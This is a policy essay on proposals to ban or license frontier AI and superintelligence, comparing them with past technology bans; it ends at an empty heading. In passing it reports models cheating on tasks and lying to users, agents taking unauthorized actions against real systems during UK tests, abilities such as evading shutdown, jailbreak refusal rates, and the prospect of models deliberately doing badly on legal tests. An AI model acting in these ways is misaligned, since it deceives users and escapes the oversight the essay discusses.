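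New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred these developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule, the closest the bill came to a ban. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state.

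The European Union's rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also tell a company to withdraw a model from the market. This power is closer to a ban than anything in the three state laws, but officials would have to justify each use.

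It isn't clear how far Europe's rules will affect models sold elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to European customers. Others point out that the safety measures in the European Union's voluntary code of practice apply to the model itself. Building a different model for each market would be expensive, so the code could become the worldwide standard for companies that sign it.

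All these laws ask companies to assess risks that nobody knows how to measure well. An engineer can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each one is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a general-purpose model can do too many things in too many settings for that. The European code tells developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts don't agree on what those are. An auditor in Illinois will have the same difficulty. Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to report near misses, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, although airlines learn about many of their problems from such reports.

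### Stricter permits

Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of these bills, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies do before selling a medicine. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is similar to the adjustable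 cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time in this industry.

A licence required only for release would not cover models that a company uses internally. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Such a model could help design its successor for months before anyone applied for a licence to release it.

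In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger". If a company now takes 180 days between such models and the wait adds 90, progress slows by a third. It would slow less if engineers could do other work during the wait.

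Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead. Large companies can afford inspectors more easily than small ones, but a power to block the riskiest training would apply to Anthropic before most of its competitors. Trump has resisted greater oversight, which puts him at odds with Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

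### From open letters to a draft treaty

In September 2025 a group of scientists, former officials and Nobel laureates issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The organizers gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and models that copy themselves without permission, but left governments to choose the list. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

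The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". This is a moratorium with no end date. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met, whereas the 2019 proposal on gene-edited babies left each country to judge its own public support.

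The most detailed plan comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They write that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but they consider superintelligence an exception. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and the halt in its development could last for decades.

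The draft treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, because outsiders can check that more easily than the model's abilities. It would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Laws and bills elsewhere use the same measure to set milder rules.

| Training operations | What applies above this level |
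|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring (draft treaty) |
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition (draft treaty) |
| 10²⁵ | Testing and reporting duties (EU); temporary pause (Sanders–Casar bill) |
| 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports (California) |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a larger replacement.

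To enforce this, governments would find the specialized chips that AI developers need and track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but less than three weeks to reach 10²², and less precise arithmetic would shorten both times. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore evade the monitoring rule quite easily, but not the prohibition.

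Limits on computation become less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve in about two years what takes 10²⁵ today. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as checks on chips. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to enforce, since an improved training method can fit in a short document. The biological weapons treaty, by comparison, does not mention research.

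A country that refused to comply could face sanctions, export controls and, if those failed, action to "disrupt" its work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the American and British bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

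*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The first covers AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining" the US government. Individuals who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, from other systems.

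*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also immediately pause work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that. The pause would end once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. A president could presumably prolong the pause by leaving jobs in the department unfilled, or shorten it by declaring the rules finished early.

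Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that on the current path the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill has little chance in a Congress that has struggled to pass much weaker rules.

### Sobel's bill and the missed date

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. That week more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence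 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said no.

The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on November 13. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day but not Sobel's, so MPs didn't debate or vote on it then. Bills from backbenchers compete for time on a few Fridays a year and seldom become law without the government's help.

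Sobel had described the bill as a way to make the government reckon with the threat, and by that standard it has done slightly better. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, obtained a Commons debate on October 26 to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Ministers are considering narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), but they have struggled to agree on which risks the rules should address and how far the rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

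### Are today's models already superintelligent?

Read literally, "match or exceed" could outlaw products already on sale. Leading models can do what is arguably a broad range of tasks. They write software and solve mathematical problems at or above the level of most professionals, and they can answer more questions about medicine and law than almost anyone outside those fields.

Whether a model is illegal under the September 3 wording depends largely on which human a court compares it with. Suppose the court lists 100 kinds of mental work, and a model matches or beats a typical adult at 85 of them, beats a typical professional at 55 and beats the best expert at 20. The model is illegal if the standard is a typical adult or professional. It may be illegal even if the standard is the best expert, since 20 kinds of work might count as a broad range.

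The wording may have been tightened by the time the bill reached Congress. Press accounts of the introduced text describe a system that exceeds human performance, and Stan writes that it must do so in "most" domains or tasks. Under that test, the model in the example is still illegal if compared with a typical adult or professional, but clearly legal if compared with the best expert. The result also depends on which tasks are listed. Computers have exceeded humans at arithmetic for decades, so more systems would count as superintelligent under a list with many kinds of calculation than under one with many kinds of negotiation.

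The phrase "easily be modified" adds another difficulty, because a developer can test its own model but can't foresee every tool that customers will attach to it. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The European Union's new ban on undressing apps has a similar gap.

American judges can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people couldn't tell what it forbids, and they would closely scrutinize one with a 20-year sentence. Congress could reduce the problem by specifying the standard of human performance and a set of tests. Developers might then train models to do badly on those tests, and the tests would need constant revision. Even if the boundary is vague, an AI that outperformed the best experts at everything would meet any of these definitions.

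In January 2026, British officials said in a House of Lords reply that both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were still being debated (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

### Banning a catastrophe in advance

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power, which avoids the comparison with humans. It covers AI that can seriously damage Britain's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The draft predates the bill's introduction and may differ from Sobel's version.

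A prosecutor would find it hard to prove in advance that an AI could overpower the army, because the only conclusive test is to let it try. If it failed, its developer would have a good defence, and if it succeeded, prosecution might no longer be possible. A definition can also be too narrow because it requires several capabilities at once. Sobel proposed a separate measure to give Britain an AI "kill switch". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the measure defines superintelligence as systems that can compromise national security, escape oversight and "upend international stability". Read literally, this would exclude an AI that could do only the first two.

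ControlAI's draft bill deals with the timing by also restricting what comes before superintelligence. Ministers would have to set precautions against improving four "precursor" skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for these skills. If a developer's work still materially improved one of them, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. A developer who had ignored that risk could be guilty of recklessness, and good intentions wouldn't be a defence.

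The draft also prohibits automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the designing and training of other AI systems without a person approving each main stage. Anyone who did this on purpose could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater, and a court would order the destruction of the models involved.

A ban aimed at a catastrophe can apply before the catastrophe happens, but only by forbidding many things that aren't catastrophic. A security company that trains a model to find holes in its customers' networks would be improving a precursor skill. So might a firm whose AI agent runs an online shop and spends the profits on advertising. The draft requires ministers to keep the precautions proportionate and to publish their reasoning, which they must review every six months. That would help, though most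 of the law would then be in the ministers' regulations. The draft's penalty for ignoring the precautions also refers to the wrong subsection.

Nuclear inspectors, who also have to act before a catastrophe, keep count of plutonium and uranium. The closest equivalent for AI is computation. ControlAI's draft would require large suppliers of computing power to keep a register of users, but it has no cap like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Plutonium is a better guide to danger than computation, however, because the amount needed for a bomb doesn't shrink as quickly as the computation needed for a given AI ability.

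### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about these issues before most of the laws and bills existed. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split on whether regulators should set red lines. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

The question was also milder than the bans in the bills. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments when crossed. Researchers who doubted even that would presumably have more doubts about prison sentences. But the 25 interviewees may not represent the field. The team invited 182 researchers, and found some of those who accepted through a training programme for AI safety research or through earlier interviewees' recommendations. University researchers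 were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at leading companies, so a different mix could have given different totals. The interviews took place more than a year ago, and opinions may have changed since.

The preference for transparency fits the laws states have passed. It also has a practical appeal, because regulators need to see what companies are doing to tell whether any have broken the rules.

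### Losing control for good

The main argument for a ban is that humanity might not get a second chance, because an AI capable of overpowering humans could make its mistakes permanent. Developers can't inspect a model's workings well enough to know why it makes a particular choice, let alone give it the goals they want. Scher and colleagues point out that people can still trick models into breaking their rules, and that models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They expect these problems to get harder as models get smarter.

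Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. These episodes show that current safeguards fail in practice. They are much weaker evidence that a more capable model would try to take over, or could.

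Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and none had data on how often superintelligence goes wrong, so the true risk could be higher or lower than they estimated. But if experts disagreed about whether a reactor had a 1% or a 10% chance of destroying the world, a regulator wouldn't treat their disagreement as a reason to license it.

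A ban should also be judged by how much more risk it would remove than the best available permit system, which is less than the total risk. If testing, inspections and a slower pace could remove most of the danger, a ban would add little. Supporters of a ban reply that no inspector can certify a system as safe when nobody knows how to make one safe, which was also the argument for not building mirror bacteria.

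### Rivals, and the price of waiting

A country that stops alone may only change who builds superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap may be smaller now. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. If the more cautious country stops, the rival that overtakes it might also take fewer precautions.

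That is a strong objection to a purely national ban, and supporters largely accept it. The American and British bills both direct their governments to seek international agreements. The draft treaty gives the United States and China independent ways to check each other, so neither has to rely on trust. Some industry leaders say they would welcome a deal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such promises are easy to make while the condition remains unmet, and Amodei has since opposed a general pause. Still, they suggest that the companies keep going partly out of fear of rivals rather than confidence in the technology.

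The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that signing a ban does not guarantee compliance. AI would be easier to monitor than germ weapons in one respect, because training the largest models takes thousands of expensive chips from a handful of factories. But chips, unlike anthrax, are also essential to ordinary business, which would make monitoring harder.

A ban would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the cost to financial markets and the risk of giving governments too much power over computing. Whether a ban would save lives overall depends partly on how much it would reduce the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. By a rough calculation, if superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths and a ban delayed it by 20 years, 120 million people would die who could have been saved. Cutting the chance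 of extinction by five percentage points would save an expected 410 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today, but cutting it by one point would save only 82 million, fewer than would die because of the delay. The ban would break even if it cut the chance by about 1.5 points.

These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations and the possibility that ordinary AI could save many of the same people. Including either would strengthen the case for a ban, while assuming a longer delay would weaken it. The calculation illustrates how someone can oppose a ban even if they think extinction is possible, or support one even if they expect superintelligence to cure diseases.

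### Can society adapt instead?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out an alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come more slowly because people and organizations take time to change. That would leave time to strengthen institutions. They consider resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

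Defenses could include faster software fixes and backups against attacks on computer networks, and better surveillance and vaccines against engineered diseases. A ban offers little protection against people who ignore it, but these measures help whether the danger comes from an American company, a Chinese one or a criminal with an open-weight model. They need no treaty, and most would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

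Supporters of a ban can agree with nearly all of this. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive AI-assisted attacks, wars and mass unemployment. They worry about AI that could defeat the defenders and leave nobody to recover. Resilience also takes years to build, and if AI came to do most AI research, its abilities might improve much faster than hospitals and power companies could prepare. Kapoor and his co-authors take automated research seriously but don't assume that it would lead to superintelligence. The two sides mainly disagree about whether it would, and building resilience can't settle that question.

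### Twenty jurisdictions and few capability bans

Countries without a leading AI company have done little to ban dangerous abilities. Schwab and colleagues examined law and policy on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reports in 20 such jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, as of July 30, 2026. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction legally required the developer of a general-purpose model to have it evaluated.

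The prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Authorities usually can't enforce a rule against using AI to attack a power station, for example, until somebody tries. Red-line campaigners want rules on the capabilities themselves, such as a limit on models that can carry out the attack unaided. Few national provisions do this, and some of those are only guidance.

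One of the study's co-authors works for The Future Society, which helped organize the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so the team had some interest in finding a gap. But the pattern is to be expected, because these governments can't easily regulate training that happens in California or Beijing, but they already have police, banking supervisors and consumer agencies to deal with local users. Four in five of the bodies responsible for AI in the sample had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Anton Leicht, an analyst whose criticism the study discusses, argues that such countries should concentrate on how people use AI because they can't constrain its builders.

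Individual countries have some power, since they can refuse to let a company sell a model to their citizens. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. Schwab and colleagues think countries can fill many of the gaps before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. Most countries would first need an agency that can act on a bad test result, because almost every evaluation body the researchers found can study a model but can't stop it.

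## How frontier AI capabilities compare with the technologies that were banned

Few governments have banned an AI capability, so the best evidence of what might lead them to is how they treated other technologies. The table below compares eleven technologies that lawmakers wholly or largely banned with seven they allowed. A "yes" in any column is a reason to ban. "Mass or lasting harm" means harm that could reach a whole society or outlive the people who caused it.

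| Technology | Outcome | Mass or lasting harm | Harm is the purpose | Substitute exists | Clear boundary | Breach detectable | Not entrenched | Offends an older norm | Mitigation distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Banned | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Poison gas, 1925 | Banned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
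| Biological weapons, 1972 | Banned | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Supersonic flight over land, US, 1973 | Banned | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CFCs, 1987–96 | Banned | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Heritable genome editing, from 1990 | Banned | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Banned | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
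| Land mines, 1997 | Banned | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asbestos, US, 2024 | Banned | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Live police facial recognition, EU, 2024 | Banned | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Undressing apps, EU, 2026 | Banned | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Bombing from the air, 1907 | Allowed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
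| Nuclear power, US, 1954 | Allowed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Arsenals of the five nuclear powers, 1968 | Allowed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Genetic engineering, US, 1976 | Allowed | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain, 2015 | Allowed | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police searches of recorded footage, EU, 2024 | Allowed | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
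| Autonomous weapons, to 2026 | Allowed | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

"Partly" marks the contested entries, for these reasons:

- Exploding bullets: a wound could reveal a breach, but the accusations of 1870–71 settled nothing. The rule against needless suffering was only taking shape.
- Poison gas: masks protected soldiers who had them, but few civilians did.
- Biological weapons: nuclear powers had a substitute and poorer countries didn't. American planners had little use for germs, while the Soviet programme was growing.
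- CFCs: by 1987 there were substitutes for spray cans but not yet for refrigerators. Governments tried a limit before a ban.
- Heritable editing and mitochondrial donation: descendants would inherit a mistake, but few families need either technique.
- Blinding lasers: the ban depends on what the designers intended. Army lawyers denied that blinding caused unnecessary suffering.
- Land mines: most armies could manage without them, but five countries bordering Russia later decided that they couldn't.
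- Asbestos: it causes fatal diseases, but by 2024 few American companies still used it.
- Live facial recognition: police can search recordings instead, more slowly. The law doesn't specify when "live" ends, outsiders can see a camera but not its software, and the European Parliament trusted safeguards less than national governments did. Searches of recorded footage have the same blurred boundary.
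- Undressing apps: a general image generator is lawful if it has reasonable safeguards. The apps had plenty of users but no powerful defenders.
- Bombing: air forces barely existed in 1907, but several powers were already investing in aircraft.
- Genetic engineering: scientists feared epidemics that nobody had observed.
- Autonomous weapons: an army has other ways to attack soldiers but not to stop twenty missiles at once. Some armies already use these weapons, and governments disagree about how much harm they would do, whether they offend human dignity and whether human control is enough.

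### Substitutes and trust

Two features distinguish the banned technologies from the allowed ones fairly well. All eleven banned technologies had at least a partial substitute, compared with only two of the seven allowed ones. Lawmakers also distrusted the available safeguards, at least in part, for all eleven banned technologies but only one of the allowed ones.

Explaining a ban by distrust of milder rules is partly circular, because people who want a ban usually say that nothing milder would work. But sometimes there is independent evidence for that distrust. The FAA banned supersonic flight over land when engineers couldn't control or properly measure sonic booms, and proposed a noise limit once they could.

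The scale of the harm is a poor guide to whether a technology was banned. It was clearly large for four of the eleven banned technologies and three of the seven allowed ones. A reactor accident is much worse than a sonic boom, yet Congress licensed reactors and the FAA banned the booms. Harmful purpose doesn't help much either, since nearly all weapons have one, including those that governments kept.

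Clear boundaries and the ability to detect violations seem to matter more for whether a ban works than for whether lawmakers adopt one. Governments banned germ weapons, blinding lasers and heritable genome editing with little hope of catching a secret violator. Scharre and Lamberth consider clear lines essential to a lasting agreement, and argue that armies at war hold back because they fear retaliation, not disapproval.

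Nuclear power is the clearest exception to the pattern. In 1954 there were other ways to make electricity, a reactor was easy to define, and no industry yet depended on nuclear power, but Congress allowed it because it trusted engineers to manage the danger and wanted the industry to exist. CFCs are the opposite exception. Governments banned them even though they were useful, profitable and in millions of refrigerators. Scientists could measure the damage, and manufacturers expected to have substitutes to sell.

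Eighteen cases can't prove much, particularly as they aren't a random sample and hindsight affects the entries. They are still a better basis for judging AI than one favoured precedent.

### Four capabilities

| Feature | Help with biological or chemical weapons | Offensive hacking | Automated AI research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or lasting harm | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
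| Harm is the purpose | No | No | No | No |
| Substitute exists | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Clear boundary | Partly | No | No | No |
| Breach detectable | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Not entrenched | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Offends an older norm | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Mitigation distrusted | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

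Anthropic uses two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged with "some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic decided in November that the successor model, Mythos 5.2, hadn't reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two exercises in which people worked with the model, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model's work. But no report scored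 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to rate its ideas as more original than they were.

The participants' opinions are weak evidence, because people who have just used a tool may misjudge how they would have done without it. The feasibility scores are more informative, and they support Anthropic's decision. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed it.

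AI's ability to help people make biological weapons is the capability with the strongest link to an existing ban. These weapons could kill on an enormous scale, and nearly every country has renounced them. But the knowledge involved also helps people develop vaccines, so causing harm isn't its purpose.

Developers can block the most dangerous subjects and leave biologists most of the benefit. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut its blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much harmless work, but it still blocks subjects such as virology and toxicology. Many biologists already rely on AI models, but few need help with the blocked subjects. Virologists lose the most from the remaining blocks, though vetted organizations can apply for a less restricted version.

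The boundary is only partly clear, because experts have to judge what a novice could do with a model's help. Testers can check models sold to the public, but they can't check a model that a company keeps to itself or see what someone asks a copy running on a private computer.

### Offensive hacking

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's engineers had reviewed the network's security and hadn't deliberately left a way in, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, AISI had announced the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended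 network.

GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a test network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore measured what the model can do, and a member of the public could get it to do much less against a real company.

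A separate test used real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security firm reports success rates on four levels of difficulty:

| Challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures also show a large jump, but one that leaves the most difficult targets out of reach.

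OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, without help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. Astra performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out this rating.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the change in AI's offensive cyber capability a major step (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). It has told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). One of its senior officials thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. But software makers released fixes at record rates over the summer without a comparable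 rise in attacks, according to Martin (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

Those fixes are the main difficulty for a ban. A programmer must find a flaw before repairing it, just as a thief must find it before exploiting it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that the head of the NCSC credits AI with speeding up such work. No other method works as fast, so a ban would leave programmers without a good substitute. Anthropic already sells a security product built on Mythos 5.1, and other companies now depend on similar tools.

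Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, but companies hire people to do it to their own networks and governments do it to each other, so the norm against hacking is weaker than the norm against germ weapons. The damage could be severe if an attack shut down hospitals or power stations, though engineers can usually restore a network. Victims often notice an attack without learning which model carried it out. In most of these respects, hacking looks more like the technologies that lawmakers have allowed than the ones they have banned.

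The reliability of the safeguards is harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI). In the earlier licensing example, with 95 benign uses and five harmful ones, a permit is better than a ban if L, the harm done by each harmful use, is below about 46 when safeguards stop 59% of the harmful uses, or below about 224 when they stop 91.5%.

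But a patient attacker is more likely to succeed than the average suggests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts suspicious ones, which should make repeated attempts harder.

### Automated AI research

METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On a simple reading, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

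The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

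METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from this that AI could be improving itself without human researchers in less than a year. That is possible, but a doubling on tasks with clear answers is weak evidence of whether a model can choose which problems are worth studying. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below the level of its human researchers.

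The harm would mostly be indirect. Faster research could bring the other three capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Human researchers are an obvious substitute, since they did all of this work until recently. But a company that went back to relying on them would fall behind its rivals, even though society would benefit.

No natural boundary separates a programmer who accepts a model's suggestions from a model that runs the whole experiment. In a statement that Field and colleagues quote, one group of scientists proposed that no AI should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". But a manager who approved a hundred experiments at once would satisfy that wording.

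The work is also hard for outsiders to see, particularly if companies keep their best research models to themselves, as most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected. One researcher gave a financial reason for doing so, suggesting that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of salaries. The leading companies are already deeply committed to this use of AI, and there is no older norm against it.

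### Superintelligence

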